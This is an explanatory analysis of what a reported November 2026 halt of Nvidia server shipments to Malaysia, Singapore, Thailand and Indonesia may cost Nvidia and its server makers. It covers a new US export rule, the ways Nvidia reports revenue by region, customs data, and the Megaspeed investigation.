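# What the November 2026 halt in shipments to Southeast Asia cost Nvidia, its investors and its server makers

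## What was stopped, and how an Nvidia chip reaches a buyer in Southeast Asia

Nvidia is an American company that designs the processors most AI developers use to train and run their models. It sells few finished machines itself. Dell, Supermicro and a group of mostly Taiwanese manufacturers build its chips into servers, the rack-mounted computers that fill data centres, and sell them to data centre operators. On 26 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told these server makers to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A new US export rule had taken effect one week earlier. It requires a government licence to send advanced chips to those four countries unless the buyer is American.

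*Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, doesn't give the number of servers or the value of the orders. Estimating the losses requires knowing which sales the rule affects and which company's accounts would show a lost sale.

### The November rule

The rule comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the arm of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. It is an interim final rule, which binds companies at once while the public can still comment on it. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November and credits the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) A law firm's client note, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues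 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives 16 November as the day the bureau filed the text for public inspection, and most accounts use that date. The grace periods run from 19 November, when the rule appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and took effect, so that is the date that matters financially.

Two of its controls bear on Southeast Asia. One depends on where the chips go, the other on who uses them afterwards.

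The control on destinations is the blunter of the two. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires companies to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that a lawful buyer might pass chips on to one barred by US law. The requirement covers exports from the United States, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers inside a country, so a Malaysian firm that takes delivery lawfully still needs a licence to sell the machines to another firm in Malaysia. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the list after consulting the State Department or the White House, which makes it risky for investors to assume that blocked servers can be sold elsewhere in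 the region.

This control has one large exemption. It requires no licence for chips bound for a company with its head office or ultimate parent in the United States, provided that certain reports reach the government. Morrison Foerster add that whoever ships or transfers the chips must file the reports, and that the American company must be the final recipient or user. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its own data centre in Malaysia if its supplier files the reports. The exemption doesn't cover Dell's sales to a Malaysian operator, because it depends on the nationality of the recipient, not the seller. The share of the four countries' demand that comes from American companies is therefore one of the largest unknowns in any estimate of the cost.

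The second control applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with a head office or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes mainland China and Hong Kong. The control does not cover commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for users of online shops and social media. The bureau decides applications case by case.

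The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which comes to roughly 15,800 units. About 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each, therefore reach the threshold. That is a small installation by the standards of AI data centres in 2026, and newer chips reach the threshold with fewer servers. Operators cannot easily stay below it by spreading the machines across several sites, since the bureau adds together data centres that share their workloads over a network.

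This control closes a gap that Chinese companies had used lawfully. Before November 2026, a Chinese AI developer could not buy a cluster in Malaysia without a licence, but it could rent one from somebody else. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that the export regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. Under Commerce Department guidance of 31 May 2026, reported by Quartz (2026), a company with its head office in China needs a licence for advanced chips wherever in the world it takes delivery, a requirement that dates from November 2023.

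Operators that were renting large volumes to such customers before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", according to the bureau. The 90 days apply to existing services on machines already in place, not to the held servers. A new server for a non-American buyer in Malaysia has needed a licence since the rule's first day.

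The only relief for goods already in transit when the rule took effect is a conditional allowance of 30 days, to about 19 December, for qualifying shipments, according to Morrison Foerster. Some deliveries that appear blocked from the dates alone may therefore have gone through.

### The shipment stop

The Financial Times reported on 26 November that Dell, Supermicro and other partners had told buyers in the four countries that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. According to The Straits Times, the newspaper relied on three people familiar with the matter. It was unclear whether the halt would last only while Nvidia and its partners worked through the requirements of the new rule. Three days before the report, Nvidia's board had reinstated Jensen Huang, the chief executive, who had resigned shortly before the rule came out.

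Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro neither confirmed nor denied this. None of them immediately responded when Reuters asked outside business hours. Later that day, Faisal (2026) reported in *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* that Nvidia had declined to comment and that Dell and Supermicro had still not responded. A refusal to comment is weak evidence either way, though a company that thought the story plainly false would have had good reason to say so, with its share price at stake.

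Later coverage adds less information than its volume suggests. *Nvidia asks partners to hold server shipments to Southeast Asia* (EconoTimes, 28 November 2026) cites the Financial Times by way of the broadcaster CNA, so it extends the coverage by two days but is not a second source. "Hold" also suggests that deliveries will resume, which the original report's three sources left open. For valuation, the evidence for the stop is a well-sourced press report of an instruction whose text, length and exceptions are not public.

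The reported stop differs from the rule in two ways. It leaves out Brazil, which faces the same licence requirement, and the report includes no exception for American companies, although the rule has one. Nvidia may have made an exception that the newspaper's sources did not mention. Or it may have stopped all shipments to Southeast Asia, which would make sense for a few weeks. The exemption depends on knowing each recipient's ultimate parent and filing the right reports, so a seller that does not yet have a system for this may find it safer to ship nothing than to sort the orders.

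The two readings lead to very different estimates of the cost. If Nvidia stopped everything, the drop in shipments in the first weeks would overstate the law's lasting effect, because deliveries to American buyers could restart once the paperwork was in order. If American buyers kept receiving their servers all along, most of the orders on hold need a licence, and whether they ship depends on how the bureau handles applications.

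### From the foundry to the tenant

To illustrate the supply chain, suppose a cloud company orders 100 servers, each with eight Nvidia chips, for a new data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. The order is worth $40 million, of which $30 million is for Nvidia's parts. All of these figures are invented.

An Nvidia chip starts at a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia doesn't own a foundry. Its main supplier is TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips and invoices Nvidia for them. Nvidia records that invoice as a cost and has to pay it whether or not the finished server reaches Johor.

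Nvidia then sells the chips, usually already mounted on boards or modules, to the server maker. It invoices the server maker for $30 million, which is Nvidia's revenue from the deal. The server maker adds ordinary processors, storage, power supplies and cooling, tests the machines and invoices the cloud company for $40 million. In some deals, a distributor can stand between Nvidia and the server maker, or a very large cloud company may agree the price and quantity with Nvidia directly and have a manufacturer assemble the machines.

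That $40 million already includes Nvidia's $30 million. If the order is lost altogether, the server maker loses $40 million of sales and Nvidia loses $30 million, but adding the two to get $70 million of lost business would count the chips twice. Adding up the losses of companies along a supply chain almost always leads to this double counting, which makes a regional disruption look far larger than it is.

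The cloud company, which operates the data centre, is the last to own the hardware. It rents out computing power to tenants by the hour or under contracts that can run for years. The tenant may be in another country, and no hardware moves at this stage, so a control on shipments could not cover the rental and the bureau wrote a separate one for remote access. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, is one such cloud company. The Straits Times describes it as an Nvidia partner that rents out computing power at its data centres and has come under scrutiny over possible illegal diversion of chips to China.

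The reported stop falls between the server maker and the operator, so it can hurt the server maker's quarter without affecting Nvidia's. A supplier normally books a sale when the goods pass to its direct customer. If a finished server was in a warehouse on 26 November, Nvidia had probably already recorded its $30 million, but the server maker had not recorded its $40 million and was left with a machine it could not deliver. Nvidia would lose sales later if the server maker cut its next chip order, and might lose nothing if the maker sold the machine to somebody else.

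Nvidia can stop shipments of servers it no longer owns, presumably in part because a server maker that defied it would risk its place in the queue for the next chips. The other reason is legal. A server built in Taiwan for a customer in Malaysia may never enter the United States, but US export controls still apply to it under the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps the worldwide scope of that provision for advanced computing. The server maker that ships the machine therefore has its own duty to obtain a licence, whatever Nvidia tells it.

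### One order, three countries

The cloud company in this example has its head office in Tokyo. Its purchasing subsidiary in Singapore receives the invoice, and the servers go to Johor, Malaysia. The server maker's $40 million sale could therefore be counted as a sale to Japan, Singapore or Malaysia.

The sale is to Singapore by billing location (the country to which the seller addresses the invoice), to Malaysia by delivery destination (where the equipment ends up), and to Japan by headquarters (where the customer has its head office). All three answers are correct, and a company can report any of them as sales by region. An analyst who adds sales to "Singapore" from one company's accounts to sales to "Malaysia" from another's may count the same servers twice or miss them.

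The five-country control applies first to the delivery destination. This order needs a licence because the servers are going to Malaysia, and the Singaporean invoice doesn't change that. The head office then determines whether the exemption applies.

| Invoice goes to | Servers go to | Buyer's head office | Main tenant | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Malaysia | Japan | Japanese company | Yes, because of the destination |
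| Singapore | Malaysia | United States | American company | No, if the shipper files the required reports |
| Singapore | Japan | Japan | Japanese company | No |
| Singapore | Japan | China | Chinese company | Yes, as before the November rule |
| Singapore | Japan | Japan | Chinese company, above the threshold | Yes, if the seller knows of the tenant |

The sale in every row is billed to Singapore, but whether it needs a licence varies. Investors therefore cannot work out how much of the business needs a licence from the total billed to Singapore alone, however precise that figure is.

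Nvidia's direct customer in this example is the server maker, which further complicates Nvidia's own books. Suppose the maker is Taiwanese and pays for the chips from Taipei. Nvidia then sends the $30 million invoice to Taiwan and the chips to a factory there, and the customer's head office is also in Taiwan. If Nvidia classifies the sale by its direct customer, the record does not mention Malaysia, Japan or Singapore, although all the chips are bound for Johor. Nvidia may know where the chips are going, but a reader could not tell from its accounts.

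Some figures reported with the story assign revenue to a country in yet another way, by the location of the Nvidia subsidiary that made the sale. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Holds Server Orders in Four Southeast Asian Markets* (2026) reported that Nvidia recorded $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72%. That subsidiary can sell to customers anywhere, so the figure doesn't show who bought the chips or where they went. It therefore doesn't measure the revenue at stake in the stop, even though the stop covers Singapore.

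## Finding Southeast Asia in Nvidia's published sales figures

Nvidia does not report a separate sales figure for Southeast Asia. Until the autumn of 2025 it reported one for Singapore, which accounted for more than a fifth of the company's revenue in the last quarter published. It did not report separate figures for Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia then, and still does not. Any estimate of the halt's cost based on Nvidia's accounts must therefore use a substitute for Southeast Asian sales, and the possible substitutes range from about 1% of the company's revenue to nearly half.

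Some of the confusion comes from Nvidia's financial year, which ends on the last Sunday of January and is named after the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2025 ran to 26 January 2025 and fiscal 2026 to 25 January 2026. News reports often call fiscal 2026 "2025".

### Singapore as a billing address

In fiscal 2025 Nvidia billed almost $23.7 billion to addresses in Singapore, 18% of its revenue, according to *Nvidia's Singapore ties and chip order outlook* (2026), a Straits Times explainer. Only the United States had more, at about $61.3 billion or 47%. Singapore's share then rose to 20.5%, or $9.0 billion, in the quarter ended 27 April 2025, according to Voronoi's *Nvidia Quarterly Revenue by Geographic Region (Q1 2015–Q1 2025)* (2025). It reached 22%, or $10.2 billion, in the quarter ended 27 July, the last for which Nvidia published a Singapore figure.

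Very little of this hardware went to Singapore. Nvidia said in its filings that customers used Singapore to centralize invoicing, while the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere". It also said that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue in fiscal 2025. A long extract from a Financial Times report, in Slashdot's *Nvidia Stopped Disclosing Singapore Sales As Revenues Hit $104 Billion* (2026), leaves it unclear whether that means 2% of all revenue (about $2.6 billion) or 2% of the Singapore line (about $0.5 billion). News Made Clear's *Did Singapore disappear from Nvidia's revenue table without explanation?* (2026) specifies worldwide revenue, so $2.6 billion is the ceiling to use.

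The 22% was mainly invoicing for US customers, according to *NVIDIA Q2 2026*, a summary of the company's earnings call for the July 2025 quarter. The hardware news site Wccftech points out that makers of gaming graphics cards, including Zotac and Inno3D, operate in Singapore, so some of the revenue came from consumer products rather than AI servers.

A few companies could shift these percentages by themselves. In the July 2025 quarter, two direct customers (companies that buy from Nvidia itself) made up 23% and 16% of its revenue. The larger accounted for more revenue than the Singapore line. If a customer of that size had moved its accounts department to another country, the old table would have shown a large shift in Nvidia's markets, even if the chips were still shipped by the same routes.

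### The switch to headquarters

In its filing for the quarter ended 26 October 2025, Nvidia began sorting its sales by the country of each customer's headquarters instead of by billing address. It explained in a footnote that a billing address often showed only where a customer centralised its invoices, and that headquarters gave "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue". Nvidia also recalculated earlier periods, so some quarters now have figures under both methods.

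The table below gives results for three quarters, taken from that filing and Nvidia's filing for the quarter ended 26 July 2026.

| Direct customer's head office | Quarter to 27 July 2025 | Quarter to 26 October 2025 | Quarter to 26 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $32.9bn (70%) | $39.2bn (69%) | $60.1bn (62%) |
| Taiwan | $8.9bn (19%) | $13.8bn (24%) | $27.0bn (28%) |
| China, including Hong Kong | $4.0bn (9%) | $3.0bn (5%) | $7.9bn (8%) |
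| Other | $1.0bn (2%) | $1.1bn (2%) | $1.3bn (1%) |
| Total | $46.7bn | $57.0bn | $96.2bn |

The table assigns each sale to the direct customer's country. Dell and Supermicro are American companies, so Nvidia's sales to them go into the United States row even when the finished servers are bound for Malaysia. Chips for a Taiwanese server maker go into the Taiwan row. The orders that Nvidia reportedly stopped therefore belong mostly to those two rows, the largest in the table, where they are mixed with sales unrelated to Southeast Asia.

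"Other" is a poor place to look for sales to the four countries. It combines Singaporean and Malaysian operators that buy directly from Nvidia with every direct customer in Europe, Japan, South Korea and the rest of the world. It also leaves out Malaysian operators that buy their servers from Dell.

Nvidia once gave more detail on the Taiwan row, estimating that 86% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the October 2025 quarter came from end customers based in the United States and Europe. Nvidia didn't publish how much of the row's $13.8 billion was data-centre revenue, but even if all of it was, the remaining 14% would be $1.9 billion, or 3.4% of Nvidia's total revenue for the quarter. That amount would include sales to buyers in Taiwan, Japan, the Gulf and elsewhere as well as Southeast Asia.

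The November rule could stop more than $1.9 billion in sales, because that estimate goes by where the end customer is based rather than where the machines end up. A European cloud company that orders servers for Johor counts as European, but it needs a licence. The corresponding note for the quarter ended 26 July 2026 gives no such estimate, and by then sales listed under Taiwan had tripled in a year.

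### Where the Singapore revenue went

Nvidia recalculated past quarters, so the two methods can be compared on the same sales. In the July 2025 quarter, the United States accounts for about $23.5 billion by billing location and $32.9 billion by headquarters. The share of revenue from outside the United States is about half by billing location and 30% by headquarters.

This comparison also limits how much of the old Singapore line could have come from local customers. The new table counts customers headquartered in Singapore under "Other", which totaled $959 million for that quarter. So at least $9.2 billion of the $10.2 billion billed to Singapore, or nine-tenths, came from companies headquartered in the United States, Taiwan or China. The true share is probably higher, because "Other" also includes Nvidia's direct customers in Europe, Japan and many other places.

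The previous quarter, which ended on 27 April 2025, fits the company's account less well. Subtracting the July quarter from Nvidia's half-year figures gives that quarter's split by headquarters, which can be compared with the split by billing that Voronoi published.

| Quarter to 27 April 2025 | By billing location | By headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $20.7bn | $25.7bn |
| Singapore | $9.0bn | within "Other" |
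| Taiwan | $7.2bn | $7.6bn |
| China, including Hong Kong | $5.5bn | $9.7bn |
| Other | $1.6bn | $1.1bn |

Here the United States gains $5.0 billion and China $4.2 billion, which suggests that "mainly for US customers" described the July quarter better than the April one. The table doesn't prove that Chinese companies had $4.2 billion of purchases invoiced in Singapore, because these are net changes and some sales may have moved between other rows at the same time. Such purchases wouldn't necessarily have broken any rule. The US government didn't tell Nvidia until April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold in China.

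The Singapore line mostly recorded sales invoiced there to foreign companies, whatever the mix of American and Chinese buyers. An investor who reads it as Southeast Asian demand is wrong about both who bought the products and where they went.

### The dispute over the change

A year after Nvidia introduced the new method, *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year* (Rogelberg, 2026), published in Fortune on 12 November 2026, connected it with Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under scrutiny over possible diversion of chips to China. Singapore revenue in the July 2025 quarter was 81% higher than a year earlier, and the next quarter's table had no line for Singapore. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal block list in June 2025, and Rogelberg wrote that Nvidia dropped the Singapore line at around the same time.

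One audit expert told Fortune that the timing was "curious", and that people would raise questions even if it weren't. Shiva Rajgopal, a professor of accounting and auditing at Columbia Business School, said nobody can tell from public information whether worries about Megaspeed led Nvidia to change the table. Nvidia didn't respond when Fortune asked about that link.

The dates match less closely than the article implies. Nvidia still published a Singapore figure for the quarter ended 27 July 2025, after the reported block, and dropped it only in November. If the company had wanted to hide its Singapore sales quickly, it could have dropped the figure one report earlier. Rogelberg also noted that Nvidia changed the method even though its earlier filings had explained the centralised invoicing. That can support either side, because readers who had the explanation didn't need a new table, but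 the old table was flawed if its second-largest row needed a disclaimer.

A narrower argument followed over whether Nvidia had explained the change at all. On 18 November the journalist and investor Nicole Perlroth wrote on X that the company had given no reason. Two days later the commentator Kevin Bass answered the same claim by quoting the footnote. News Made Clear sided with Bass, and the filing supports him, since the explanation appears directly under the first table that used the new method. No filing can show whether that was Nvidia's only reason.

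Losing the 22% figure did little harm to estimating the cost of the halt, because it measured invoices rather than deliveries. The accompanying statement on how much Nvidia delivered to Singapore was more useful. In the notes that use the new method, Nvidia warns that the shipping location may differ from the customer's headquarters, and it gives no figure for deliveries to Singapore or any other country.

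### The $104 billion

The largest figure in circulation comes from the separate accounts of Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary, a legally distinct company that Nvidia owns. The Financial Times examined those accounts in November 2026. According to the extract in Slashdot, the subsidiary had revenue of $117.8 billion in the 12 months to January 2026, of which $13.6 billion came from sales to another Nvidia company. Subtracting those internal sales, so that the group doesn't count the same chips twice, leaves $104.2 billion from outside customers, up 72% on the year before.

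The EconoTimes report that cited this figure alongside the shipment stop also described the restrictions as interrupting business in "a lucrative regional market", so a reader could easily mistake the figure for the size of that market.

But a booking subsidiary is only the seller named in the contract. It issues the invoice and records the revenue, while the chips can travel from a factory in Taiwan to wherever the customer wants them, so its revenue doesn't show where they went. The Financial Times noted that only a small quantity of Nvidia's chips ends up in or passes through Singapore.

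The subsidiary's small profit fits that description. It earned $53 million on revenue of $117.8 billion, less than five cents on every hundred dollars. In the same year, Nvidia (2026) reported a group-wide gross margin of 71.1%, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods. The Singapore company presumably buys chips from other parts of Nvidia at close to the price it charges customers, so the profit arises elsewhere in the group.

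This figure is different from the old Singapore line, though the extract confuses the two when it attributes the $23.7 billion of fiscal 2025 to "the Singapore office". The $23.7 billion was the amount billed to customers with Singapore addresses, whichever part of Nvidia sold to them. The subsidiary's own revenue was far larger, as its growth of 72% to $104.2 billion implies about $60.6 billion from outside customers in fiscal 2025. At least $37 billion of that, or three-fifths, must have been billed to customers outside Singapore, because Nvidia billed only $23.7 billion to Singapore in total.

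On a like-for-like basis, Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary grew by 72% in a year, while Nvidia as a whole grew by 65%, to $215.9 billion. The subsidiary's share of group revenue rose from about 46% to about 48%. Comparing $23.7 billion with $104 billion would make the Singapore business appear to have more than quadrupled while investigators were looking into Megaspeed, because the two figures are not measured on the same basis.

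In February 2025 the pseudonymous writer kakashiii111, in *Random Memories from When Nvidia and Singapore Were in a Relationship*, asked why Nvidia listed its Singapore company as one of only three significant subsidiaries, even though Nvidia had no special research or operations there. The same sales figures explain the listing, because a company that books nearly half of the group's sales is significant even if it does little apart from invoicing.

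### Four measures of the same year

Fiscal 2025 is the best year for comparison because all of these measures exist for it. Nvidia's total revenue that year was $130.5 billion. The headquarters figure comes from edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, a copy of the note in Nvidia's fiscal 2026 annual report, which restates the figures for fiscal 2025.

The last column is illustrative. It multiplies each share by the $115.8 billion of revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter ended 25 October 2026, to show what the region's sales would have been if that measure gave its actual share of current sales.

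| Measure | Fiscal 2025 | Share of total | Same share of $115.8bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booked by the Singapore subsidiary | about $60.6bn (derived) | about 46% | about $54bn |
| Billed to Singapore | $23.7bn | 18% | about $21bn |
| "Other" on the headquarters basis | $4.4bn | 3.3% | about $3.9bn |
| Delivered to Singapore | under $2.6bn | under 2% | under $2.3bn |

An investor who used the subsidiary's share would estimate that the halt put more than 20 times as much in sales at risk as one who used deliveries to Singapore, though both figures come from Nvidia.

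The subsidiary's revenue is the most misleading figure because it includes sales to customers worldwide. The billing figure overstates deliveries to Singapore at least ninefold and leaves out the other three countries, except where a buyer there had its invoices sent to Singapore. The "Other" figure is smaller, but only by accident, because it includes sales to European and Japanese companies and leaves out most of what reaches Southeast Asia through server makers.

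The figure for deliveries to Singapore is relevant because the November rule applies by destination, but it covers only one of the four countries in the shipment stop. It may also be incomplete for Singapore. Nvidia was describing its own products and shipments, so if it counted chips by where it handed them over, the 2% would leave out a server that Dell built elsewhere and then delivered to Singapore. The deliveries also included equipment for American companies, which the rule exempts.

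An order that plainly needs a licence can be missing from all four rows of the table, so even the bigger numbers aren't safe upper limits. In the invented order for Johor, Nvidia's $30 million sale to a Taiwanese server maker is counted under Taiwan by both billing location and headquarters. Nvidia delivered nothing to Singapore, and the Singapore subsidiary's revenue includes the $30 million only if that subsidiary was the seller.

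The two largest figures can also overstate sales to Southeast Asia. Suppose an American cloud company has its invoices sent to Singapore, buys from the Singapore subsidiary and installs the chips in Texas. Both figures include that sale, though chips bound for Texas need no licence under the November rule's control on destinations.

### What the filings can and cannot establish

The headquarters table counts direct customers with head offices in the four countries under "Other", so they cannot have bought more than that category's total of $1.28 billion, or 1.3% of Nvidia's revenue, in the quarter ended 26 July 2026. Their purchases must have been well below that unless Nvidia has almost no direct customers in Europe, Japan or South Korea.

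Nvidia's filings don't provide an upper or lower limit on sales of chips that reach the region inside other companies' servers. Its split of revenue by type of buyer helps a little. In the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia attributed $48.7 billion of data-centre revenue to "hyperscale" customers, the largest cloud companies, and $40.3 billion to a group made up of AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises. The non-American operators that now need licences are probably mostly in the second group, but that group covers the whole world and Nvidia doesn't break it down by country.

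None of the figures above include the effects of the shipment stop, which falls in the quarter that began on 26 October 2026. Later filings are unlikely to reveal the cost either. If the stop cost Nvidia $1 billion of sales to Taiwanese server makers, the loss would be less than 4% of the row's total, which grew by $18 billion in the year to July 2026, and nobody outside the company could separate it from ordinary changes in orders. An estimate has to start instead with the equipment that arrives in the four countries.

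## Estimating how much equipment is really delivered to the four countries

By a rough estimate, equipment delivered to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia accounts for $4 billion to $12 billion of Nvidia's revenue a quarter at the company's present size. The estimate is based on customs records of equipment entering the four countries, the number of machines their data centres have enough power to run, and purchases by a few large buyers that journalists and investigators have traced. The range is wide mainly because the customs figures are from spring 2025.

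### Customs data

The most useful trade figures are Malaysia's. Nenni's *Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Malaysia Break New Record* reposts figures from kakashiii111, the pseudonymous writer who had questioned the role of Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary. They show that Malaysia imported nearly $2 billion of graphics processors, the kind of chip Nvidia makes, in March 2025 and nearly $3 billion in April. The market research firm TrendForce relayed a total of $5.33 billion, which it compared with Nvidia's revenue for one quarter.

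If that period was February to April, February's imports were only about half a billion dollars. Multiplying by twelve would give about $6 billion a year from February's figure and $36 billion from April's. One month's figure is therefore almost useless for estimating a year, and even a quarter is a small sample when one large buyer can fill a new building in a few weeks.

Spring 2025 was also an unusual time to measure. The AI Diffusion Rule, an American regulation due to take effect on 15 May 2025, would have limited chip exports country by country, so buyers had a reason to order early. Tom's Hardware connected the rule with the surge in shipments from Taiwan to Malaysia. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia had jumped once before, in December 2023, shortly after Washington tightened its controls on sales to China.

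Customs codes create another error because they sort goods by type, not by maker. A total for graphics processors can include chips from Nvidia's rival AMD and cards for gaming computers. A total for servers includes ordinary processors, memory, storage and the server maker's margin. In the hypothetical Johor order, customs officers would record $40 million, but only $30 million of that would be Nvidia's revenue.

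Adding the totals for finished systems and components can count the same chip twice. Tom's Hardware noted that Malaysian companies were importing both from Taiwan, and that the components might include accelerators such as the H100. If a factory imports a chip, builds it into a server and sends the server abroad for testing, the chip can enter Malaysia again when the server returns, and be counted once under each heading. Adding Taiwan's exports to Malaysia's imports is a more obvious mistake, because both record the same shipments.

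Some of the goods are also re-exported. Malaysia has a large electronics industry, so a chip can arrive there, go into a server and leave for a data centre in Texas. An estimate should exclude such chips because they don't reflect demand in Malaysia.

Smuggled chips, by contrast, should be counted when estimating the cost of the halt. If a Malaysian company takes delivery of a server and later sends it illegally to China, Nvidia's revenue still came from an order for delivery to Malaysia, and the same order would now need a licence.

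Trade records show very little of this traffic. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or 0.25% of the $5.33 billion. C4ADS warns that its findings almost certainly understate the real volume, because it counted only chips named in the documents.

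Singapore's import figures would be even harder to use, because so much of its trade just passes through the port. Nvidia's statement that Singapore received less than 2% of its shipments by revenue is better evidence, though it dates from fiscal 2025. The available evidence for Thailand and Indonesia is mostly about individual purchases.

### Converting megawatts into chips

A data centre's power supply limits how many chips it can run, so power capacity can be used to check the trade figures. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, applies this check to OBON, a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total, so it is unclear where OBON could have run them all.

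Dividing the $2.5 billion by 100 megawatts puts the price of filling a data centre with AI servers at roughly $25 million per megawatt, or slightly less, since the servers needed more than 100 megawatts. Grunewald's figures for Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, are at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 per chip. At that price, OBON's servers would have held about 74,000 chips, or 740 per megawatt.

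That works out at 1.35 kilowatts per chip. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, and the other server parts and cooling could account for the rest, so the figures are at least consistent. Newer machines fit fewer chips into a megawatt but cost more. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 system holds 72 chips and draws around 130 kilowatts before cooling, or about 550 chips per megawatt.

If "a few hundred megawatts" means 300, Thailand's data centres could hold at most about 220,000 chips of the older kind, in servers worth $7.5 billion. This maximum is unrealistic because it would require every data centre in the country to remove its ordinary computers. The $7.5 billion would also be spread over the years that operators took to buy the servers, so annual sales would be lower.

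In Johor, Singapore and Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, 100 megawatts of AI capacity means up to $2.5 billion of servers. It is hard to know how much of the capacity is for AI. Older data centres in Singapore run banking systems, websites and ordinary cloud services, so converting all their megawatts would greatly overstate the number of chips. American cloud companies, whose purchases are exempt, occupy some of the remaining capacity.

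Announced capacity is even less reliable as a measure of deliveries, because it includes sites that haven't been built. *How Jensen Huang Built the Backdoor Route* (Emont, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes a visit to a site in Senawang, an hour outside Kuala Lumpur, where a Chinese company plans to use Nvidia's chips. The site covers an area the size of 117 football fields, and workers were still excavating it in November 2026, so it can't have taken delivery of servers that month. Industry leaders told the reporters that Malaysia could become the world's second-largest data centre hub, after Virginia, and some of that growth will need Nvidia chips in 2027 and later.

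### Purchases by individual companies

Megaspeed has the most published figures of any buyer, but they conflict. A letter to Nvidia dated 2 December 2026, released by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), cites the Wall Street Journal for purchases of nearly $12 billion of chips between March 2024 and June 2025. Grunewald reports $4.6 billion over a longer period, from 2023 to November 2025, based on Bloomberg's work on import records. C4ADS also gives $4.6 billion and says that Bloomberg and the New York Times described Megaspeed as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia.

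Differences in dates can't explain this gap, because the $4.6 billion covers more months than the $12 billion. The $4.6 billion is a minimum, and import records may miss shipments that used another company's name or another port. The $12 billion might include orders that Megaspeed had placed but not received, or chips that went outside the region. Spread evenly over the months it covers, the $12 billion comes to $2.25 billion a quarter, about 6% of Nvidia's average quarterly revenue in those months, while the $4.6 billion comes to about $0.4 billion.

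The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* linked at least $7.5 billion of chip shipments to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, who is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Grunewald notes that these shipments went through Chinese companies and that it is unclear how many were also Megaspeed purchases. Adding the $7.5 billion to either Megaspeed total could therefore count some shipments twice.

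The US government has not announced charges against Megaspeed. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) said it was leading a criminal investigation of the company that had begun in 2024 as a Commerce inquiry into possible export violations. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person in June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling chips. Renting computing power to Chinese companies such as Alibaba was generally legal before the November rule.

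Accounts of what happened to the hardware still conflict. According to Grunewald, Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. It said it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang (2026) said "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" and promised that Nvidia would continue to investigate.

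Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, so Megaspeed's own orders should not be among the servers held in November 2026. Megaspeed still shows how large a single customer in the region could become. Its Chinese tenants presumably looked for capacity elsewhere.

Some of them may have found it through Aivres, a California server maker formerly called Inspur. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified it as one of two Chinese-owned American companies buying those chips. According to trade records cited by CBS and relayed by Faisal, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, an average of about $0.7 billion a quarter. Asia Times, summarising an earlier New York Times investigation, adds that more than $3 billion of it was computers with Blackwell chips, a generation newer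 than the H100.

The US government has not accused Aivres of wrongdoing. In 2023 it put Aivres's parent, the Chinese server maker Inspur Group, on the Entity List, a list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. Aivres itself is not on the list.

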